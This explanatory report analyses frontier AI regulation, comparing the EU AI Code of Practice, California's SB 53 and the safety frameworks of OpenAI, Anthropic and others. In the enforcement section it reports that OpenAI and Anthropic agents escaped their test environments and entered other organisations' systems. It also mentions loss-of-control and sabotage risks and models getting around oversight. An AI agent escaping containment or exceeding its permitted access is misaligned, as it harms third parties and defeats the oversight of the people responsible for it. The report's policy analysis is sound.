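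After releasing a model, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also be able to read any chain of thought, the intermediate text the model produces while working on a problem. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

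### Incidents and updates

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the type of incident and runs from the day the company learns its model was involved.

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
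| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if the company is not certain that its model was involved but considers it reasonably likely. After its initial report, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also report cyberattacks that injure nobody, which California often does not require.

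A signatory must review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or another development undermines it. The review must list each time the signatory departed from the framework and explain why. SB 53 also requires a yearly review, but not a record of such departures. For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the Model Report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one will replace it within a month.

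### What the public can read

| Material | The AI Office receives | The public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The full text, unredacted | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Model Report | The full text, except what national security law protects | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Incident reports | The first, interim and final reports | Nothing that the code requires |
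| Detailed records of architecture, tests and safeguards | On request, for at least 10 years after release | Nothing that the code requires |

The company may remove anything from the summaries that is commercially sensitive or would weaken its safeguards. The condition in the third column also lets it argue that publication is unnecessary. In California, by contrast, companies must publish the framework itself but need not send the state what they redact. Outside researchers may therefore learn more from a company's Californian documents, while regulators may learn far more from its European ones.

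### Who signed, and what the others must do

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. OpenAI uses one document as its framework for both the EU and California. Many of the other signatories are small companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter requires little of them. The experts who drafted it assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

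Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. In July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code, and no Chinese developer appears on the list of signatories. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission says the code imposes no obligations and only helps providers meet those they already have. The code's rule on outside evaluators gives Kaplan's complaint some support, since Article 55 of the Act requires evaluations and adversarial tests but doesn't expressly require outsiders to conduct them.

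A company that does not sign must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares those measures with the code, so a company that rejects the code, such as Meta, may still have to measure itself against it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

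### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and fine providers (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, far more than any penalty in the American frontier AI laws. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

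Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. According to the same article, employees and contractors can report suspected breaches to the AI Office through an anonymous whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a model can complain to the office about its provider. Members of the public cannot use the general complaints tool to report a laboratory they believe has ignored its framework, because the tool excludes Articles 53 to 55.

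The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August according to Mätzler, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines, and the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

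On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins, in which the companies' agents left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had since changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

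Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall view. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told reporters that officials had learned of some cases from the press and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The code's deadlines do not help when a company is unaware of an incident, because they start only when the company learns that its model was involved.

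The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

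Any proceedings would face a dispute about jurisdiction, because lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers the incidents, as *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission would have a stronger case for any model that was already on the market when the incident happened, because the exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market.

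### Does the code weaken the law?

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code, and they held three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders and governments. One objection to the code is that companies helped to shape the rules that bind them, and could be expected to dilute them. Companies could comment on every draft and refuse to sign the result, which gave the drafters a reason to keep the large laboratories content.

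The drafts give the objection some support. The safety part of the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments, and the final chapter has 10. Much of the difference is consolidation. The rules on external evaluation, for example, moved into a measure and an appendix. But whistleblower protection weakened. The draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate, while the final text lists non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

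Defenders can reply that Article 55 would be hard to enforce without the code. An investigator can check little against a duty to "assess and mitigate" risks, but can easily identify a missing tier, a late report or an absent outside evaluator. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of what the EU expects from frontier developers. The code has arguably also raised expectations of companies that never signed it. In November, Virkkunen described the use of external experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, although the explicit requirement is in the code.

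The reply is convincing for procedures but much less so for the level of safety, where the code relies on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". Even some of the procedures are still unclear. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The analysis includes a detailed checklist for the measure that defines those responsibilities, which it found most in need of clarification.

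Officials also need the expertise to challenge a company's account of its risks. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit technical specialists faster and at higher pay. The AI Office has since gained a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. They could help the office judge whether a company has good grounds for calling a risk acceptable.

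## How do compliance frameworks differ from companies' voluntary policies?

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, but it still calls its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

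The compliance frameworks cover more kinds of risk than the voluntary policies and include much smaller disasters. But they are weaker on models that a company uses only internally, and OpenAI's compliance framework leaves outside review to the company's discretion.

### Which harms count

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the harm threshold in California's statute, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework has a much higher threshold. Harm counts as "severe" there only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would meet only the first threshold.

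Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework differ in a similar way. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most extreme outcomes, such as existential threats, and that the company deals with statutory definitions in "separate compliance frameworks". A report under the voluntary policy that a model poses little catastrophic risk therefore does not show that the risk is also low as SB 53 defines it.

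| | Anthropic's compliance framework | Anthropic's voluntary policy | OpenAI's compliance framework | OpenAI's voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Existential threats or destabilisation of global systems | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
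| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
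| Capability levels | Two tiers for each risk | Four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation | Two levels, High and Critical |
| Internal use | Some uses | Regular reports on internal models that pose significantly greater risks | Some cases, where a model might get around oversight | Safeguards during development at the Critical level |

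Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, but its voluntary policy no longer does. When Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations, Williams and Freund point out. The policy had only ever listed cyber operations as under "active assessment", and Anthropic gave no reason for dropping them. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now think these risks unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Yet in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, the Future of Life Institute reports. The compliance framework's first tier for cyberattacks covers meaningful help with an attack, and its second covers fully autonomous operations.

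The EU's code is probably why both compliance frameworks cover harmful manipulation, since only that code requires companies to consider it. Anthropic did not list it when announcing its framework in December. The March 2026 version has two tiers for it, which the company treats as exploratory. One covers helping to set up an influence campaign, and the other covers running one autonomously with techniques that adapt to the audience.

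OpenAI's framework has a table of tiers for each of the other three risks, but none yet for harmful manipulation. It has only a short paragraph that describes the company's approach as exploratory and "this risk tier" as subject to further research. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than tests before it. This argument has some merit, because the danger of an influence operation depends on who runs it and at what scale, and tests before release can't show either. Still, the European code requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks. OpenAI's public document is the framework itself in California but only a summary for European purposes, so the full text that the AI Office receives may contain the missing tiers.

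### Thresholds without numbers

OpenAI's tiers for cyber and weapons risks have no numerical pass marks, although it describes the cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds" and says the weapons tiers quantify what a model can do. A model reaches Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI's staff set certain test scores in advance as warning signs, but the framework does not give the scores, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment".

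These tiers closely follow the High and Critical levels of the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI adopted California's much lower measure of harm without making its thresholds any stricter. To reach a tier, a model that could help someone kill 60 people has to meet much the same criteria as one that could help kill thousands.

Anthropic's compliance framework is also qualitative. According to the Future of Life Institute, it links each capability threshold to a safety argument that the company must be able to make. The company's most precise threshold, for automated research, is in its voluntary policy. Anthropic will consider this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider it crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly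 to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Since July 2026, the policy has specified that progress at a constant pace does not count, even if it would have slowed dramatically without AI tools.

Both companies have a reasonable excuse for avoiding numbers. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. The company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that it is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

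Both companies say they have erred on the side of caution when faced with this uncertainty. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, but its framework describes this as an example of past conduct and does not commit the company to doing the same again.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies and gave all of them less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. California's statute gives the newer compliance frameworks a numerical threshold for the size of a disaster but not for its probability.

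### What the verbs commit a company to

Under the firmest commitment in OpenAI's compliance framework, a model whose remaining risk is too high "is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" that sufficiently reduce the risk. By including this commitment, OpenAI created a duty that California's legislature had left out, although the European code has a similar provision for signatories.

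The duty is limited because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the sentence does not identify who at the company makes that decision. The compliance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews whether releases are safe. To prove a breach, California would probably have to show that OpenAI itself had judged the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. OpenAI has committed to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, so there should be a record that the state could demand.

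The sentence also restricts only deployment. OpenAI adds that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which implies that a riskier model might not be, but the compliance framework never requires OpenAI to stop developing one. The Preparedness Framework does include halting development, OpenAI's strictest response to a dangerous model, among its measures at the Critical level, but no law requires OpenAI to follow that document.

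Much of the rest of OpenAI's framework is in the present tense. One line on security reads: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This means that OpenAI runs its models in isolated environments that normally limit outside connections. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that such lines describe practices the company is free to change, because OpenAI introduces the framework as an account of its "current" processes. That argument looks weak, because SB 53 obliges the company to comply with whatever protocols its framework documents. If the line was untrue when OpenAI published it, the Act's ban on misleading statements would also apply.

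OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and that this "may include" independent evaluators. It could consult no one for a year and still comply with that passage. California's Act probably permits this, since it only requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties. The European code normally requires outside testing before release, so OpenAI's wording is much less adequate there. In practice, OpenAI does more than its wording requires. The Future of Life Institute ranks it first among the nine companies for risk assessment, partly because of its work with outside testers.

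Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "will" far more often but attaches narrow conditions. The company regularly publishes Risk Reports, which assess its models' dangers. It will obtain at least one outside review of a report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. But a model counts as "highly capable" only once it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic decides whether it has. In February Anthropic wrote that none of its current models required a review, although it was running pilots.

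Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, has also been able to request an outside review. Anthropic promises to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this check does not cover whether the resulting decisions were safe.

### Internal use and changes

Two of the ten topics in SB 53 concern models that a company uses internally, and OpenAI and Anthropic both treat them cautiously. OpenAI applies its compliance framework to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Anthropic's compliance framework also deals mainly with released models. Some internal uses "may" fall under the same processes, and Anthropic was still developing separate processes for others when it updated the framework in March, according to the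 Future of Life Institute.

Anthropic promises more in its voluntary policy. Its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, must cover any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes internal models that carry out large-scale research fully autonomously. If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. California receives confidential summaries about internal use, but the public learns about it through what Anthropic publishes under this voluntary policy.

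The voluntary policy is also stricter about changes. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the compliance framework. Material changes go to a safety committee of the nonprofit's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight" rather than approval. OpenAI has 30 days after the update to publish the changes and its reasons, the longest delay SB 53 allows.

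A public record of changes is useful even when a company can change its policy freely. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes that without one, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment. Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary policy between February and July 2026, and readers can see small retreats in the change log. In July, for instance, the company stopped promising to share completely unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, because some of the information had become too sensitive to circulate widely. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees.

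### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The Future of Life Institute's index lists one safety framework each for Google DeepMind and xAI. This doesn't prove that either company relies on a single document to meet its legal duties, because the index can omit a compliance framework. It lists only the Preparedness Framework for OpenAI, although OpenAI had published its compliance framework six days before the index's evidence cutoff of 3 June 2026.

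Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. Its critical capability levels mark a risk of severe harm, and a lower set marks a risk of harm that is significant but not severe. Alert thresholds warn that a model may soon reach a critical level. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, misalignment and automated research, a range close to that of the two compliance frameworks. The index's main criticism is that outsiders cannot tell which internal body could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

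A dispute over Google's Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini model, shows what is at stake when one document serves as both a voluntary policy and a compliance framework. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* asked whether Google had published any for an update to Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that the system ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had conducted further ones. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Model Republic to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on a new model, though this is unproven. Google risks embarrassment over the passage if it belongs to a voluntary policy, but if Google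 uses the same text as its framework under SB 53, the Attorney General could investigate what "meaningful" meant.

The index lists two documents for Meta, the Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1, July 2025) and the Advanced AI Scaling Framework (version 2, April 2026), so the second appears to replace the first rather than serve as a separate document for regulators. Meta rates models as moderate, high or critical risk. It uses benchmark scores for some cyber risks, and a model that scores below the threshold on a simple set of challenges cannot be rated above moderate. Meta discloses no comparable thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

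The index describes xAI's Risk Management Framework, dated 20 August 2025, more than a month before Newsom signed SB 53. Unlike most of its rivals, xAI set numerical limits for biological and chemical misuse and for loss of control. The Institute considers these limits "effectively non-binding" because xAI did not tie them to release decisions. The framework also concerns events that cause more than 100 deaths, double California's threshold, so it would omit some incidents that the Act covers, and xAI would have to revise or supplement it to comply.

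METR lists Microsoft among the twelve companies with a published safety policy, and Microsoft has signed the European code, but it is not among the nine companies in the index. California requires it to have a framework only if it develops frontier models of its own.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Before February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary policy contained what it called a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. However, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The first version limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic later broadened it. Many readers still took the commitment as binding, and the company did not correct them.

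The policy was under pressure shortly before it changed. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold at which a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway, admitting that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped both the duty to make the case and the pledge to pause.

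Anthropic kept a weaker form of the pledge. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances. The blogger thezvi described the new position more critically in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if somebody else releases one first.

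The change probably did not trigger any duty under SB 53, because Anthropic had designated the Frontier Compliance Framework, not its voluntary policy, as its framework under the Act. A critic could object that a company should not be able to choose which document the Act covers by labelling it, since the old policy also consisted of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. But even if a court agreed, Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the day the change took effect, within the Act's 30-day limit.

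The answer would be different if the December compliance framework had contained the same pledge. Anthropic would then have remained bound by the pledge after the February announcement until it revised the framework, and would have had to publish and justify the revision. It is unclear whether the framework contained the pledge. Anthropic's December summary mentions tiers, mitigations, security and incidents, but no pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute's account of the March version describes how Anthropic judges whether a model needs further safeguards, but doesn't mention a pledge either. Summaries can leave things out, so these two suggest, but don't prove, that the framework had no such pledge.

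As a signatory to the European code, Anthropic has promised to proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Its compliance framework, as quoted in the index, bases acceptability on the probability, scale and consequences of harm, and makes no allowance for what competitors do. Its voluntary policy, however, now lets it proceed when the risk from the whole industry is high, on the grounds that its own models add relatively little, provided that its board and the Trust approve. A release could therefore pass the voluntary policy and fail the compliance framework, even though the voluntary policy is meant to go beyond the law.

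### Shelter for ambition, or a way to promise less?

On a sympathetic reading, separating voluntary policies from compliance frameworks lets companies set ambitious goals in public. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, part of its voluntary policy, includes goals the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One is to build a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Few lawyers would let a company publish that goal if missing it could lead to a $1 million fine. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that developers would have to honour the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties".

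The less sympathetic reading is that a separate document lets a company promise the state as little as possible. OpenAI writes that its framework is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of various laws. That baseline is undemanding. CSIS found that the stricter state bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. A company that limits its binding promises to this minimum may have to change very little.

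Neither reading fits all the evidence. Anthropic gave up its most ambitious promise in its voluntary policy, even though that policy was free from legal penalties. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. On the other side, both compliance frameworks cover dangers that the voluntary policies omit, and OpenAI's rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk is stricter than anything in SB 53.

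The second reading is nonetheless more persuasive, because the demanding promises, such as OpenAI's to halt development and Anthropic's to publish reports on internal models, are in voluntary policies that the companies can rewrite whenever they choose. OpenAI could weaken the case against it by making a binding promise to use outside testers, as it already does regularly. Replacing "may" with "will" would change little in practice, although OpenAI would then risk a penalty whenever it released a model without them.

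## What can a compliance framework add to a voluntary policy?

A legal duty adds little if companies already keep their voluntary promises, and their record is mixed. In 2023 the White House drew up voluntary commitments on AI, which leading companies then publicly adopted. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public information to score each company against a rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

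These scores reflect disclosure as well as conduct, so a company with a low score may have done little or may have done more than it published. The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them, and many of the commitments were so vague that it was unclear what a company had to do.

Not every company kept its 2024 Seoul promise to publish a safety policy. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed under its former name, Zhipu, but the Future of Life Institute found no public framework from it when comparing eight companies' frameworks with the European code in late 2025. The institute also found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Publishing a policy is also not enough, because the published policies give little detail about how much risk a company will tolerate, and several companies have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

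A law can make companies publish something if they have not done so voluntarily, though none of this evidence isolates the effect of SB 53. It is harder to say whether a legal duty also improves what companies write and do. Scholars of regulation have long studied that question in other industries.

### Enforced self-regulation

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out a model called enforced self-regulation. The government compels each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and public interest groups can comment. Breaking an approved rule is against the law. The company sets up an internal compliance group to enforce the rules, and the regulator audits that group. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator or face criminal liability.

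The model is meant to address a problem with general rules. When a legislature writes one rule for every business, the rule tends to be either enormously complicated or bland, such as the requirement that company accounts be "true and fair". A defendant can nearly always find an expert to call its accounts fair. A rule written for one company can be short and specific, which makes a breach easier to prove. The regulator can also change it faster, without worrying about setting a precedent for other companies.

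Company inspectors may also see more than officials do. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew the date in advance.

California and the EU have each adopted parts of the model.

| Element | Ayres and Braithwaite's model | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
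|---|---|---|---|
| The company writes its own rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A regulator approves them | Yes | No | No |
| The rules must meet a minimum level of safety | Yes, set by the legislature | No | Risks must be "acceptable" |
| Internal enforcement | An independent compliance group | The company describes its own arrangements | An assurance role, supported by internal audit |
| Staff must report managers who overrule them | Yes | No, but the Act protects some staff who choose to report | No |
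| Breaking the company's own rule is an offence | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |

The book's closest match to SB 53 is an American rule on oil spills. Companies that produced, distributed or stored oil had to write a spill-prevention plan, and could owe $5,000 for each day they departed from it. An engineer had to certify the plan, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed it only if a spill occurred. SB 53 does not require a similar certification.

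American coal mines work under a stricter system, in which the safety regulator approves each mine's plan for supporting its roof. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received a 60-day prison sentence for failing to follow one of these plans.

Unless a regulator must approve a company's rules, the state has little defence against weak ones. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that even when a regulator reads every draft, they have no satisfactory answer to firms that write rules to evade the spirit of the law. As a partial remedy, they suggest a strict default rule, which applies unless the company persuades the regulator to accept an alternative. For frontier AI, a default might require three weeks of outside testing before every release. Linden, the imaginary company that consults experts "where appropriate", would then have to persuade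 the regulator to accept its vaguer promise or do the three weeks of testing. SB 53 has no defaults, so where Linden's framework is vague, the Act supplies no other safety standard.

### When should government regulate planning?

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide regulation by the stage of a company's work it targets. A government can prescribe measures, such as a particular filter on a chimney, or results, such as a limit on what leaves the chimney. It can also require the company to study its own risks and plan how to control them, which they call management-based regulation.

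They expect planning rules to have the clearest advantage when two conditions hold:

- the government cannot cheaply measure the harm it wants to prevent, so it cannot enforce a required result;
- companies differ greatly from one another, or their technology changes quickly, so no single prescribed measure suits them all for long.

Frontier AI meets the measurement condition fairly well. Coglianese and Lazer give accident prevention as an example of a problem where the government often has no clear measure of performance other than the disaster itself. A regulator cannot wait for a catastrophe that kills 50 people to learn that a company's safeguards were poor. Tests of a model's abilities are an imperfect substitute. Anthropic found that in biology, passing the quick tests no longer shows whether a model is dangerous. Regulators can measure some narrower results, though. They could require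 filters to block a given share of a fixed set of harmful requests, as Harrow's framework does.

The argument based on variety is weaker. The federal rule on managing hazardous chemicals covered more than 25,000 facilities, from drug factories to sewage works, whereas few companies develop frontier models, and their systems are broadly similar. The argument still holds because frontier AI technology is changing quickly, and under Coglianese and Lazer's definition, an industry is uniform only if its technology also stays stable over time.

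Even then, the theory does not support leaving everything to the company. Coglianese and Lazer note that regulators can require planning for one part of a problem and set fixed standards for another. The United States Department of Agriculture, for example, requires meat plants to plan for food safety and sets limits on *Salmonella*. In AI, protecting model weights from theft is a better candidate for fixed standards than judging whether a new ability is dangerous, because much of securing weights is ordinary computer security. SB 53 leaves both tasks to the company and fixes mainly procedural matters, such as deadlines for reporting incidents.

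Because there are so few companies, cost is also a weaker excuse for not reviewing their frameworks in advance. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that advance approval becomes too expensive when a regulator has too many sites for its budget. In their example, the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked the money to approve fish processors' plans beforehand, while its better-funded Canadian counterpart did approve them. Coglianese and Lazer also think a regulator should get involved early when it is hard to specify what makes a plan acceptable, or when companies have reason to hide what they find, and both are true of frontier AI. A state office could read a dozen frameworks in a few weeks, but it would need staff able to tell a good threshold from a bad one.

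### Why the duty to comply matters most

Coglianese and Lazer also model the choice a company faces. The company first decides whether to make a plan, at a cost of *C*. At that point it knows only the expected value, *E(M)*, of its net gain from carrying out the plan. By planning, it learns the actual gain, *M*, which can be negative. The government can impose an expected penalty (the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it) of *P₁* for not planning and *P₂* for planning but not following through. Once it has a plan, a company that cares only about its own costs will follow it if *M* is greater than −*P₂*, meaning that compliance costs less than the expected penalty.

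| Does planning pay for the company? | Does following the plan pay? | What the government needs to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: *E(M)* exceeds *C* | Yes: *M* is positive | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No: *M* is negative | Following the plan, with enough openness to judge the planning |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the case in the last row is the most common. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to fit the row above it better, since they wrote safety policies when no law required them. They find it harder to keep a promise when doing so would delay a model and a competitor is about to release a rival. The duty to follow a framework could therefore affect these companies much more than the duty to write one, which changes little for them. A company that has never published a policy probably belongs in the last row and needs both duties.

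A duty to follow the plan can discourage a company from planning. In the two authors' example, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover an improvement worth $1 million to it. Its expected gain is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a safeguard that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the company to spend $2 million on it. The expected gain becomes an expected loss of $100,000, and the company would rather not plan.

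SB 53 limits this effect by requiring large developers to plan, but it does much less to stop them from planning vaguely. OpenAI's statement that it "may" consult outside experts is the kind of wording the model predicts. Vague wording was also common in voluntary policies, however, so the law is not necessarily the cause.

The penalty also has to be large enough to deter a breach. Suppose a company promised to delay releasing a model, and the delay would cost it $20 million in lost sales. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so the company would save $19 million by breaking its promise, even if it were certain to pay the maximum for one breach. Several violations, a court order or angry customers could change the calculation.

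### Pollution, food and oil

The best evidence that planning rules work comes from pollution regulation. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to analyse that use and plan how to reduce it. A state-authorised planner certifies each plan, but the plan stays secret and the company need not follow it. Coglianese and Lazer report that about 80% of surveyed facilities still carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. The state partly credits the law with a 41% fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999. It also claims an 87% fall in toxic emissions, but many other New England states without such a law also did better than the national average.

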